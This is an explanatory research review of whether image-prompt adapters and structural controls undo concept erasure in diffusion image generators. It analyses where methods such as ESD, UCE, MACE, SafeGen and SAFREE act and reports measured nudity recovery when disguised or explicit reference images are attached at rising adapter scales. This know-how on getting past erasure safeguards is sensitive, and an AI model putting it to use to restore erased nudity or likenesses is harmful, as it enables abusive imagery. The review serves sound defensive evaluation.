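# Image-prompt adapters and structural controls on concept-erased image generators

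## What are erased models, image-prompt adapters and structural controls?

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the way it samples, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, usually nudity, a living artist's style or a real person's face. Developers turned to it because generators learn from enormous, barely filtered collections of web images, and retraining on a cleaner collection is expensive and doesn't fully work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stability AI's retraining for Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours. The new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. An erased checkpoint is the saved weights of a model after concept erasure.

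Most erasure methods change how the model responds to text. Users can also steer a generator with an add-on, a separately trained module that gives a frozen generator another kind of input. An image-prompt adapter accepts a reference picture, and a structural control accepts a pose, a depth map or an outline. Few researchers have directly tested whether these add-ons bring back erased concepts, so much of the answer has to be inferred from where each component sits in the model.

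### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. At each step a network, the denoiser, predicts which part of the current state is noise. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most early erasure research, does this in a compressed space. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts: an autoencoder that shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and expands it again at the end, a U-Net that denoises the latent, and a text encoder that turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. The text encoder usually comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions.

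Inside the U-Net, alongside ordinary convolutions, sit two kinds of attention layer. Self-attention lets each patch of the image draw on the other patches, which helps keep a face or a car coherent. Cross-attention lets each patch draw on the prompt. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write it as

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad Q = fW_Q,\quad K = cW_K,\quad V = cW_V$$

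where *f* stands for the image features, *c* for the text vectors, and *d<sub>k</sub>* for the length of a key. The *W* matrices are learned weights. Each patch has a query, and each word has a key and a value. Where a query matches a key, the softmax gives that word a large weight and more of its value flows into the patch. The projections *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* are therefore the only route from the words to the picture in an unmodified Stable Diffusion.

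Gandikota and colleagues compared cross-attention and self-attention in two similar images of a car, made from different prompts, only one of which contained the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention contributed in both images. This is one example from one block of the network, but it suggests that some of the model's information about cars is in layers that no word controls directly.

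One more mechanism matters. At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The scale α is greater than 1, and *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 7.5 as the typical setting.

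### Where the erasure methods intervene

Concept erasure differs in principle from machine unlearning. Unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen particular training examples, whereas erasure aims to remove a concept, regardless of which images the model learned it from. Xie and colleagues insist on the distinction, though many researchers use the terms interchangeably.

The best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is guidance with the sign flipped. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tune a second copy towards this target:

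$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here *ε<sub>c</sub>* is the noise that the frozen copy predicts from the concept's name, and *ε<sub>∅</sub>* is the noise it predicts from an empty prompt. Guidance adds the difference *ε<sub>c</sub>* − *ε<sub>∅</sub>*, and this target subtracts it, scaled by η. Training needs the concept's name but no pictures of it. The effect of fine-tuning depends on which weights it changes. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u tunes everything in the U-Net except those. When the team erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, images from prompts that named him lost his style, and other painters' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from images in other painters' styles. The team recommends ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts that lead to nudity never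 mention it.

Later papers often write just "ESD" without specifying the variant, which causes confusion. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as a cross-attention edit. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes ESD-u as the variant that freezes everything except cross-attention, which is backwards. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) defines the variants correctly.

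Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training at all. It solves for a new projection matrix by least squares:

$$\min_{W} \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j \rVert^2$$

The sum over *E*, the concepts to erase, maps each one to the output that the old matrix gave for a stand-in *c<sub>i</sub>*\*. For example, an artist's name might be mapped to "art", and "nudity" is mapped to the empty prompt. The sum over *P* keeps the outputs for a list of other concepts close to their old values. UCE applies this edit to the key and value projections in less than a minute. *PIU* (2026), a paper on removing people from identity-conditioned generators, states the premise that conditioning reaches the image features only through those projections, so editing them should be enough.

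Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) edit the same two projections in *MACE*, but found that the text encoder spreads a word's meaning to other words in the prompt. They replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the token that closes the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first uses a closed-form edit to remove the concept from the surrounding words. It then trains a small low-rank correction (a LoRA) for each concept and merges all the corrections into one pair of matrices. MACE erased up to 100 concepts together.

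The remaining methods change other parts of the model. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between searching for a prompt that revives the concept and updating the model against that prompt. Updating the text encoder gave a better balance of robustness and image quality than updating the U-Net, and users can plug the updated encoder into other diffusion models. SafeGen, by Li and colleagues, tunes the self-attention layers on a small set of images, without text, so that the model stops generating explicit images whatever the prompt. They report that it removed 99.4% of sexual content in tests with varied prompts, including adversarial ones.

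*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) filters prompts without changing the model's weights. It builds a subspace of the text-embedding space from a list of unwanted terms, finds the prompt tokens close to that subspace, and projects them out of it. The further the projection moves the prompt, the more denoising steps use the filtered version. A second filter weakens related features in the latent.

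| Method | Part it changes | How it picks out the concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Text key and value projections in cross-attention | Words | Gandikota and colleagues |
| MACE | The same projections | Words, plus images the model generates from them | Lu and colleagues |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Words | Gandikota and colleagues |
| ESD-u | The other U-Net layers | Words, during training | Gandikota and colleagues |
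| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Words, including adversarial prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| SafeGen | Self-attention layers | Images | Li and colleagues |
| SAFREE | No weights, only sampling | A list of words | Yoon and colleagues |

Text-keyed erasure defines the unwanted concept with words and suppresses the model's response to them. UCE, MACE, ESD-x and AdvUnlearn are clearly text-keyed, and so is most of SAFREE. ESD-u is harder to classify because it learns what to suppress from a name but stores the result in layers that act on every image. SafeGen is the only one of these methods that does not use words.

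All of these date from 2023 and 2024. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, examined seven erasure methods and recovered the "erased" concepts from every one without changing any weights. Newer papers still build on the older methods or use them as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x and UCE as baselines, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE with sparse matrices. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE as a baseline for newer generators but excludes MACE because it cannot be applied to autoregressive ones. In the experiments of *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), UCE barely helped and ESD produced more unsafe images than the unmodified model. A weakness in ESD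 or UCE therefore affects the field's baselines, but the latest defences may or may not share it.

### The recovery rate

Researchers measure how often an erased concept comes back using the recovery rate, the share of outputs in which a detector finds the concept. Papers also call it the attack success rate or the concept reproduction rate. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, attacked models with optimised prompts and got a rate of 100% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 73.24% after ESD had erased nudity. Adding adversarial training directly to ESD lowered the rate to 43.48% but worsened image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 18.18 to 26.48.

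A rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts and detector produced it. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 17% of the benchmark's 4,703 prompts. Pham and colleagues ran the same model on the same benchmark with a nudity detector and counted 382, about 8%. This gap between two measurements of an unmodified model is a good reason to compare rates only within a single paper.

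### What the add-ons let a user do

IP-Adapter, which Hu Ye and colleagues released in 2023, lets a user prompt an image generator with a reference image, with or without text. The generator produces a new image that carries over the reference's subject, look or style. For example, a photograph of a ceramic vase plus the words "on a beach" should give a similar vase on a beach. The adapter scale, written λ, sets how strongly the reference image influences the output relative to the text. At zero, the reference image has no effect. The adapter leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds a separate cross-attention path for image features, a design that *AnyEdit* (2024) also uses for image editing.

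ControlNet, published the same year by Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala, lets a user fix the layout of a picture by supplying a map. The map can be a stick figure for a pose, a greyscale image in which brightness stands for depth, or a line drawing of edges. Users can draw one or extract it from an existing photograph with standard software. The text prompt determines what the map leaves out, so the same stick figure can become an astronaut or a ballet dancer. A pose map records little more than the position of the limbs, while a detailed edge map can preserve most of the outline of the original photograph.

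### Why an add-on fits an erased checkpoint

An add-on is trained once, on the original generator, and other people can attach it to whatever version they have, including an erased one. It connects to particular layers and requires arrays of particular sizes there, and none of the edits above changes those sizes. UCE replaces a projection matrix with another of the same dimensions. MACE trains extra modules but merges them into the original matrices. SAFREE and the text-encoder form of AdvUnlearn leave the denoiser's weights unchanged.

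Matching shapes guarantee only that the add-on will run. To work well, it must also receive features similar to those it was trained on. The evidence that it does is indirect but fairly good. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most, so each weight can drift by only about 0.01 in total, and in practice many steps cancel out. Image quality also holds up. Zhang and colleagues measured a Fréchet distance of 16.7 for the original model and 18.18 after ESD. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.49 before editing and 15.09 after erasing 100 artists. After erasing 500 artists, the distance rose to 72.40, so the edited model can no longer be assumed to be nearly identical to the original.

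In erasure research, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained small erasing modules on one model and moved them to related models, including community variants, without retuning. Their paper, *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, shows that small modules can still work when moved between models with the same base. It doesn't show that an image-prompt adapter works on an erased checkpoint, because the erasing modules suppress concepts and don't accept images. The result also doesn't extend to models with a different architecture, because their layers don't match.

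### Who is affected

When a company hosts an erased model and also accepts reference images or control maps, erasure covers only some of the inputs users can send. The company can also refuse certain add-ons and screen both the uploads and the generated images. Lu and colleagues accept that output filters and adjustments during sampling work when users can reach a model only through an API, but note that anyone with the source code can bypass them.

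People who download open weights are in that situation. They choose their own add-ons, and no operator checks the output. They can also switch off a safeguard in the sampling code, such as SAFREE's. Gandikota and colleagues proposed ESD to solve this problem, arguing that removing the concept from the weights makes a model "safe to distribute". They supported this claim by testing the erased model with text prompts. A downloader with enough example images could fine-tune the concept back in, as Pham and colleagues point out, but that takes computing power and some skill, whereas a ready-made add-on requires no training.

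## How does an image prompt get past an edit to the text pathway?

UCE and similar methods change what the denoiser receives when a prompt contains particular words. A reference image reaches the denoiser without any words, so whether an edit affects the image's influence depends on where the adapter connects. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the connection in enough detail to check each erasure method against it.

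### From reference image to denoiser

Earlier adapters turned the reference image into a few vectors, appended them to the text vectors, and sent the combined list through the model's existing cross-attention. Ye and colleagues thought this could lose details specific to images, because the key and value projections were trained on text. They compared several adapters on 5,000 captioned photographs, scoring how similar each output was to its reference. IP-Adapter scored 0.828, compared with 0.648 for the style version of T2I-Adapter and 0.736 for the global control in Uni-ControlNet, both of which use the older design.

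IP-Adapter starts with a CLIP image encoder, which condenses the reference into one vector. CLIP's training gave matching pictures and captions similar vectors, so the image vector records much of what a caption would mention, along with the picture's style. A small projection network expands it into four tokens, each as long as a text vector. New key and value projections then read those tokens at each of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers. With a reference attached, a layer computes

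$$Z_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V + \lambda\cdot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

$$Q = ZW_q,\quad K = c_tW_k,\quad V = c_tW_v,\quad K' = c_iW'_k,\quad V' = c_iW'_v$$

The first term is ordinary text cross-attention, where *Z* is the image features entering the layer, *c<sub>t</sub>* is the text vectors and *d* is the key length. The second term applies the same operation to the image tokens *c<sub>i</sub>*, which have their own keys *K′* and values *V′*, and multiplies the result by the adapter scale λ. The *W* matrices are learned projections, and *Z*<sub>new</sub> is the layer's output.

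The text and image terms of the sum share only their queries. Each softmax runs over its own tokens, so a patch's attention weights on the words don't affect its weights on the image tokens.

Ye and colleagues initialised *W′<sub>k</sub>* and *W′<sub>v</sub>* as copies of *W<sub>k</sub>* and *W<sub>v</sub>* from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained them, together with the projection network, on about 10 million captioned images. The trained matrices are stored in the adapter's own file, so a developer who later edits *W<sub>k</sub>* in a checkpoint doesn't change them.

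### Global, grid and face versions

In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) sort versions of IP-Adapter by what the encoder passes on. The version above is global, because a single vector summarises the whole reference image.

A grid version takes features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, which keeps a separate vector for each region of the picture. In Ye and colleagues' design, a small transformer with 16 learnable tokens gathers information from this grid, and those 16 tokens replace the four. The output follows the reference more closely, but it also picks up the reference's spatial layout, which can make the results less varied.

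The face version, which Chen and colleagues call mixed, combines CLIP's grid features with an embedding from a face-recognition network. Chen and colleagues write its projection as

$$\text{proj}(e_f, e_c) = \text{MLP}(e_f) + s\cdot\text{Perceiver}(e_f, e_c)$$

where *e<sub>f</sub>* is the face embedding and *e<sub>c</sub>* the CLIP features. MLP is a small feed-forward network, Perceiver is an attention network that combines both inputs, and *s* is the "structural scale". At *s* = 0 only the face-recognition network determines the tokens. At higher values CLIP contributes the structure of the face.

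The analysis below applies to all three versions because they feed the same kind of second attention term, but their inputs differ in how closely they are tied to language. CLIP's training matched the global vector to captions but didn't explicitly align the grid features with anything. A face-recognition network compares faces with faces and needs no names. Erasing a celebrity's name therefore doesn't change the face embedding, although this is an inference from the design and not a test result.

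### Which terms each erasure method changes

The adapter must first work on the altered checkpoint. Ye and colleagues attached theirs, without retraining, to three community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and to version 1.4, which many erasure experiments use. Their evidence is a set of example images. Chen and colleagues found that an adapter trained on Kolors, an open generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, produced less faithful faces on a fine-tuned inpainting version of the model. They suspect that the fine-tuning broke the compatibility. A heavy erasure edit could cause the same problem.

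Assuming the adapter does fit, the equations show which quantities each method can reach.

| Method | Text keys and values | *K′* and *V′* | Layers that both branches share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, MACE | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| ESD-x | Changed | Unchanged | Queries changed, if the tuning covers the whole cross-attention layer |
| AdvUnlearn (text-encoder form) | Changed, through *c<sub>t</sub>* | Unchanged | Unchanged |
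| ESD-u | Same projections | Unchanged | Self-attention and convolutions changed |
| SafeGen | Same projections | Unchanged | Self-attention changed |
| SAFREE | Changed, through *c<sub>t</sub>* | Unchanged | Latent features filtered during sampling |

**UCE, MACE and other edits to the text projections.** *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the edited matrix as *W* + Δ, where Δ is the change that erasure adds. Δ acts only on vectors that pass through that matrix, which with IP-Adapter are the text vectors. The image tokens go through *W′<sub>k</sub>* and *W′<sub>v</sub>* instead, so *K′* and *V′* are the same as on the original model. The same holds for the sparse matrices of *Empty SPACE* and for LocoEdit, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes as a closed-form edit restricted to the layers and attention heads most responsible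 for a concept.

Older adapters send image vectors through *W<sub>k</sub>* and *W<sub>v</sub>*, so Δ would act on the image as well. It is unclear how much of the concept Δ would remove, because the developer fitted it to text vectors. IP-Adapter's separate projections make it more faithful to its reference, but they also prevent the edit from acting on that reference.

The notation in this literature can obscure the separation between the text and image projections. In MACE, Lu and colleagues use *W′<sub>k</sub>* for the edited text matrix, while the adapter uses the same symbol for its unrelated image matrix. In *Conceptrol*, He and Yao (2025) write the image and text terms with the same matrix symbols, as if both used one set of projections. Taken literally, their formula would mean that the edit also affects the image tokens, but Ye and colleagues state explicitly that the image projections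 are additional, trained parameters.

The image term as a whole can still change a little because its queries come from *Z*, and by the second cross-attention layer *Z* already contains what the edited text branch added in the first.

*TRACE* (2025) analyzes the ideal case, in which a concept word's keys and values match those of a substitute word in every cross-attention layer, in every head and at every step. It proves that the edited model, given a prompt with the concept word, then follows exactly the same denoising path as the original model given the substitute. The proof is by induction, showing that if everything up to one layer is identical, the next layer's output is identical too.

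*TRACE* proves this for text alone, but the induction still holds when an image prompt is added. *K′* and *V′* depend only on the reference and the adapter, so they are the same in both models. The queries match because all the earlier layers match. A perfectly erased model with a reference image is therefore equivalent to the *original* model with the same reference and a neutral prompt. IP-Adapter was built to draw the content of a reference under a neutral or empty prompt.

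Real edits only approximate the theorem's condition. UCE solves a least-squares problem, and Lu and colleagues showed that neighbouring words carry traces of the concept. These imperfections can let extra traces of the concept through the text branch, but they give the edit no new control over the image branch.

**AdvUnlearn and other edits to the text encoder** change *c<sub>t</sub>*, and with it the text keys and values. Kim and Qi describe a closed-form example, ReFACT, which makes a low-rank change to the CLIP text encoder. Xie and colleagues describe SafeText, which pushes the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their old positions while holding safe ones near theirs. Neither method changes the image encoder, so *c<sub>i</sub>* stays the same. Ye and colleagues used a larger image encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, rather than the one from the CLIP model that supplies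 Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder.

**ESD-x** is less clear-cut than UCE. Gandikota and colleagues describe it as tuning the cross-attention layers, which include the query projection *W<sub>q</sub>*. If the tuning changes *W<sub>q</sub>*, it also changes how patches read the image tokens. But training uses prompts that name the concept, with no reference image, so the new queries aren't trained to ignore a picture of it. The tuning could weaken an image prompt slightly or not at all, and the equations don't determine which.

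ESD-u and SafeGen leave both sets of cross-attention weights unchanged and edit layers that process the sum of the text and image terms. An altered self-attention layer can therefore damp a concept after the adapter has added it to the features. Chen and colleagues tested both methods with IP-Adapter attached. ESD-u lowered the share of explicit images, but the share rose again as they increased the adapter scale. They conclude that tuning the layers outside cross-attention doesn't erase nudity as a global concept.

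**SAFREE and other methods that act during sampling.** SAFREE's prompt filter has no effect on *c<sub>i</sub>*. Its latent filter acts after the image's contribution has been added, so it might filter out some of that contribution.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents a method that modifies the cross-attention values, which the paper describes as the visual "what" pathway. The method removes the part of each value vector that points along a target direction, after adjusting that direction to protect concepts that should survive. An image prompt supplies a second set of values, *V′*. The method can remove the concept from *V′* only if the code applies it there and the concept points the same way in both sets. The second condition is plausible because both sets contribute to the same features and *W′<sub>v</sub>* began as a copy of *W<sub>v</sub>*.

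The argument for UCE, MACE and ESD-x rests mostly on the equations, because Chen and colleagues chose not to test these methods. They reason that adding IP-Adapter amounts to changing the weights of the cross-attention layers, and that it would be inappropriate to evaluate a defence after altering its main component. This is a loose description of the architecture, since the adapter leaves the edited matrices in place and adds a term beside them. Their choice makes some sense as a matter of fairness to the defence, but people who download the model can still add the adapter.

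### A toy example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single value measures how strongly a layer's output contains an erased style. The text branch contributes 1 before erasure and 0 after. The reference image has four tokens, one with a style value of 1 and three with a value of 0. If a patch's query matches the style token well enough to give it an attention weight of 0.9, the image branch contributes 0.9λ.

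Now suppose that the edit also halves the shared queries, which halves the scores that go into the softmax. Before the change, the style token outweighed each of the others by 27 to 1 (0.9 against 0.033). Halving the scores takes the square root of that ratio, about 5.2 to 1, so the weight on the style token becomes 5.2 / (5.2 + 3), or 0.63. If the edit shrinks the queries to zero, each of the four tokens gets a weight of 0.25.

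| λ | Original model | Text branch erased | Text branch erased, queries halved | Text branch erased, queries zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

At λ = 0 erasure looks perfect in all three erased columns, and that is the setting a text-only test measures.

Weakening the queries doesn't turn off the image branch, because each patch's softmax weights over the image tokens always add up to 1. To block the style through the queries, an edit would have to turn them towards image tokens that don't carry it.

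ESD-u and SafeGen instead damp the sum afterwards. If later layers pass on a third of the style, the output falls from 0.90 to 0.30 at λ = 1 and from 0.45 to 0.15 at λ = 0.5. The damped output still grows with λ, which fits the pattern that Chen and colleagues measured for ESD-u, though a toy model can't show that this is the cause.

A real layer adds vectors instead of single numbers. The denoiser repeats the operation in 16 layers over dozens of steps, with normalisation and nonlinear layers in between, so a value of 0.9 does not mean the style appears in 90% of the pictures.

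### What guidance does to the image term

To make classifier-free guidance possible with two conditions, Ye and colleagues dropped the caption during training 5% of the time, the image 5% of the time, and both together another 5%. At sampling time they apply guidance to both conditions at once:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing, \mathbf{0}) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(c_t, c_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing, \mathbf{0})]$$

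The first argument is the text and the second the image, **0** stands for a CLIP image embedding filled with zeros, and α is the guidance scale. The expression in brackets splits exactly into two parts:

$$[\epsilon(c_t, c_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing, c_i)] + [\epsilon(\varnothing, c_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing, \mathbf{0})]$$

The left part is what the words add when the reference image is already there, and the right part is what the reference adds under an empty prompt. Text-keyed erasure changes the left part but has almost no effect on the right, which contains no concept word. Guidance multiplies both parts by α, so if the reference contains the erased concept, guidance exaggerates it just as it would have exaggerated the concept when named in a prompt to the original model. Ye and colleagues document the guidance formula, while the split and its consequence for erased models follow from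 algebra.

Negative prompts have a related weakness. A user or operator replaces the empty text in the unconditional run with a word such as "nudity", so that guidance steers away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion, which also acts during sampling, likewise steers away from a concept defined in text. Chen and colleagues found that most settings of these defences weakened as the adapter scale λ rose. They call this intuitive, because a higher scale attenuates the text prompt. But λ doesn't multiply the text term in the attention formula, so the text is attenuated only in the sense that it becomes a smaller share of the sum. The guidance away from the unwanted word stays roughly constant while the reference image's influence grows.

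### When the image and the text disagree

In Ye and colleagues' examples, the text and image prompts are compatible. He and Yao tested a case where they conflict. They gave IP-Adapter a reference image of a book and the prompt "a photo of a statue reading a book". At a low scale, the output didn't preserve the particular book. As they raised the scale, the statue reading a book became a statue made of books.

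They traced the failure to where the image tokens act. With the scale set to zero, they generated pictures from text alone and computed where attention to the reference image would have gone. They then marked the intended object with a segmentation tool and measured how well each attention map separated it from the rest of the picture, using the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Attention to the object's name scored up to 0.99, while attention to the reference image never scored above 0.38 in any layer, so it favoured the wrong regions. In one example, attention to a reference photograph of an avocado also fell on a dog elsewhere in the picture.

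He and Yao found that IP-Adapter doesn't attach the reference image to any word. They didn't study erased models, but this helps explain why an image prompt still works when a word has been erased. An edit that breaks the link between a name and its appearance breaks a link the adapter doesn't use. Their remedy uses the attention map of a chosen word to confine the reference to that word's region, which would make the image prompt depend on the text pathway. If a developer had erased that word, the map might no longer mark the right region, though nobody seems to have tried this.

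Erasure also differs from an ordinary conflicting prompt because it usually replaces the concept with something neutral instead of opposing it. After UCE maps an artist's name to "art", a prompt with that name gives the text branch a meaning compatible with almost any painting, including a reference in the artist's own style. ESD's training target opposes the concept more directly, since it subtracts the concept's direction whenever the prompt contains the name. An ESD-x checkpoint may therefore suppress the concept in a reference image more strongly when the prompt names it than when the prompt is empty, because the model learned the subtraction as a response to the name.

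## Does nudity come back when an image prompt is attached?

The only direct tests found so far, by Chen and colleagues in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, suggest that nudity comes back with ESD-u and, less clearly, with SafeGen. With IP-Adapter attached, an ESD-u checkpoint produced nudity in close to 80% of images in the worst case, about as many as the same model without erasure. SafeGen kept the share near 17% by one detector's count, but another detector flagged up to 96% of its images as unsafe.

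The team got both results with disguised references, which look like ordinary paintings to a person but which the adapter treats as explicit. They didn't test an openly explicit picture on an erased checkpoint, although that is the more obvious thing for a user to try.

### How the tests worked

Chen and colleagues mainly studied whether a harmless-looking picture can make a service with IP-Adapter return sexual images. They tested a few erasure methods only as possible protection, so the paper's erasure results are more limited than the rest.

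They paired each of 20 WikiArt paintings with 50 text prompts, which gives 1,000 images for every combination of model, reference type and adapter scale. They used the untouched paintings as a control and the disguised versions as the test. For the openly explicit reference they generated only 250 images per combination, and the supplement shows a single explicit picture for this task. The explicit results therefore measure how well each model copies one particular nude. The 1,000 images generated from disguised paintings aren't independent trials either, since they come from only 20 paintings.

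The team tested global and grid adapters on two base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, and a grid adapter on a third, Kolors.

The recovery rates come from two detectors. An image counts towards the nudity rate if NudeNet finds any of five kinds of exposed body part. Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses CLIP to judge the whole image and gives the unsafe rate, which the paper calls the NSFW rate. Depending on the model, NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of sexual images, and the safety checker missed between 3.2% and 6.4%. False alarms were under 1% for NudeNet but reached 5.6% for the safety checker on one SDXL version. NudeNet tends to fail when the image quality is poor or the body is small, which matters a good deal for SafeGen.

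### Unerased models with an openly explicit reference

On a model with no erased concepts, IP-Adapter reliably copies an explicit reference image once the scale is high enough. Each cell gives the nudity rate, then the unsafe rate, in per cent.

| Adapter scale | SD 1.5, global | SD 1.5, grid | SDXL, global | SDXL, grid | Kolors, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.0 / 22.0 | 9.6 / 5.6 | 7.2 / 2.4 | 5.6 / 2.4 | 6.4 / 4.0 |
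| 0.5 | 90.4 / 94.8 | 69.2 / 69.6 | 65.6 / 63.6 | 65.6 / 58.0 | 88.8 / 86.8 |
| 0.75 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 100 / 100 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 100 / 99.6 | 100 / 100 |
| 1.0 | 99.2 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.8 / 95.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

With the untouched paintings, the nudity rate never exceeded 2% and the unsafe rate never exceeded 7%, so the reference picture is clearly responsible. This is expected, because the adapter is designed to reproduce what it is given, but the results still provide a ceiling against which to judge an erased model. The outcome also depends sharply on the scale. Someone who tested only at 0.25 would conclude that most of these models rarely produce nudity from an explicit reference.

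### Unerased models with a disguised reference

Chen and colleagues made the disguised paintings in two ways. The rates below are for the more effective version, which they also used against the erased models.

| Adapter scale | SD 1.5, global | SD 1.5, grid | SDXL, global | SDXL, grid | Kolors, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.5 / 21.7 | 7.9 / 6.6 | 3.3 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 1.1 |
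| 0.5 | 76.0 / 86.5 | 50.5 / 69.8 | 29.8 / 41.8 | 22.4 / 49.6 | 35.6 / 46.6 |
| 0.75 | 83.1 / 94.8 | 82.2 / 94.8 | 57.3 / 79.9 | 58.8 / 94.7 | 70.5 / 76.0 |
| 1.0 | 81.4 / 95.3 | 70.6 / 94.6 | 54.1 / 85.1 | 54.5 / 95.8 | 69.9 / 77.0 |

The nudity rate is lower than with the explicit reference in all 20 cells. It also drops a little in every column from a scale of 0.75 to 1.0, while the unsafe rate stays about the same or rises. Chen and colleagues found that image quality fell as the scale increased, so they suspect NudeNet missed bodies in the worse images. If so, the nudity rates at high scales are underestimates.

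### ESD-u

The team attached the global adapter to an ESD-u version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave it the disguised paintings. ESD-u lowered both rates, and the model still followed ordinary paintings about as well as before. But the rates rose with the scale, and the team concludes that anyone can bypass ESD-u "effortlessly" once the scale is high enough.

The ESD-u rates are plotted without a table, so it is hard to tell how much protection remained at each scale. The supplement gives worst-case nudity and unsafe rates that are both near 80%. On the same kind of reference, the unerased model peaked at 83.1% for nudity and 95.3% for unsafe content. So at the worst setting, ESD-u prevented very little of the nudity that NudeNet detects and lowered the rate flagged by the safety checker by perhaps 15 points.

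ESD-u does better against attacks through text. Chen and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts to revive an erased concept, without any adapter. The nudity rate was 58.5% for unerased Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at most 35.4% for ESD-u, about 39% lower. A separate team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), benchmarked 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and found that ESD-u removed 44% of the nudity that Ring-A-Bell prompts produced. The base models and detectors differ, but the rough agreement makes it less likely that the Trojan Horse result comes from a badly trained ESD-u checkpoint.

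ESD-u's failure doesn't show that a stronger edit to the same layers would also fail, because ESD-u is a weak method by current standards. In the same benchmark, which trained each text-only method on 14 keywords covering nudity, violence and horror, ESD-u cut unsafe images by only 5.4% across four collections of prompts, compared with 70.6% for AdvUnlearn. The benchmark paper attributes ESD-u's poor result to settings that have to be tuned for each concept. Gandikota and colleagues had trained their nudity version on the single word "nudity", so the 14 keywords may have suited it badly.

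ESD-u remains partly effective because it can reduce nudity after the adapter has added it, but a larger adapter scale adds more. ESD-u was also trained on a word that the adapter never supplies, which probably weakens it further.

### SafeGen

Chen and colleagues attached the global adapter to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with self-attention layers tuned by SafeGen, again using only disguised references. They ran no unerased baseline on 1.4, so the unerased model in the table is version 1.5.

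| Adapter scale | Unerased SD 1.5: nudity | Unerased SD 1.5: unsafe | SafeGen: nudity | SafeGen: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.5% | 21.7% | 17.7% | 47.3% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 86.5% | 18.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.75 | 83.1% | 94.8% | 17.2% | 95.9% |
| 1.0 | 81.4% | 95.3% | 16.6% | 95.7% |

SafeGen's nudity rate, as measured by NudeNet, stayed flat as the scale rose, and at full scale it was about four fifths lower than the unerased model's. Measured with the safety checker instead, SafeGen gave no useful reduction at scales of 0.5 and above.

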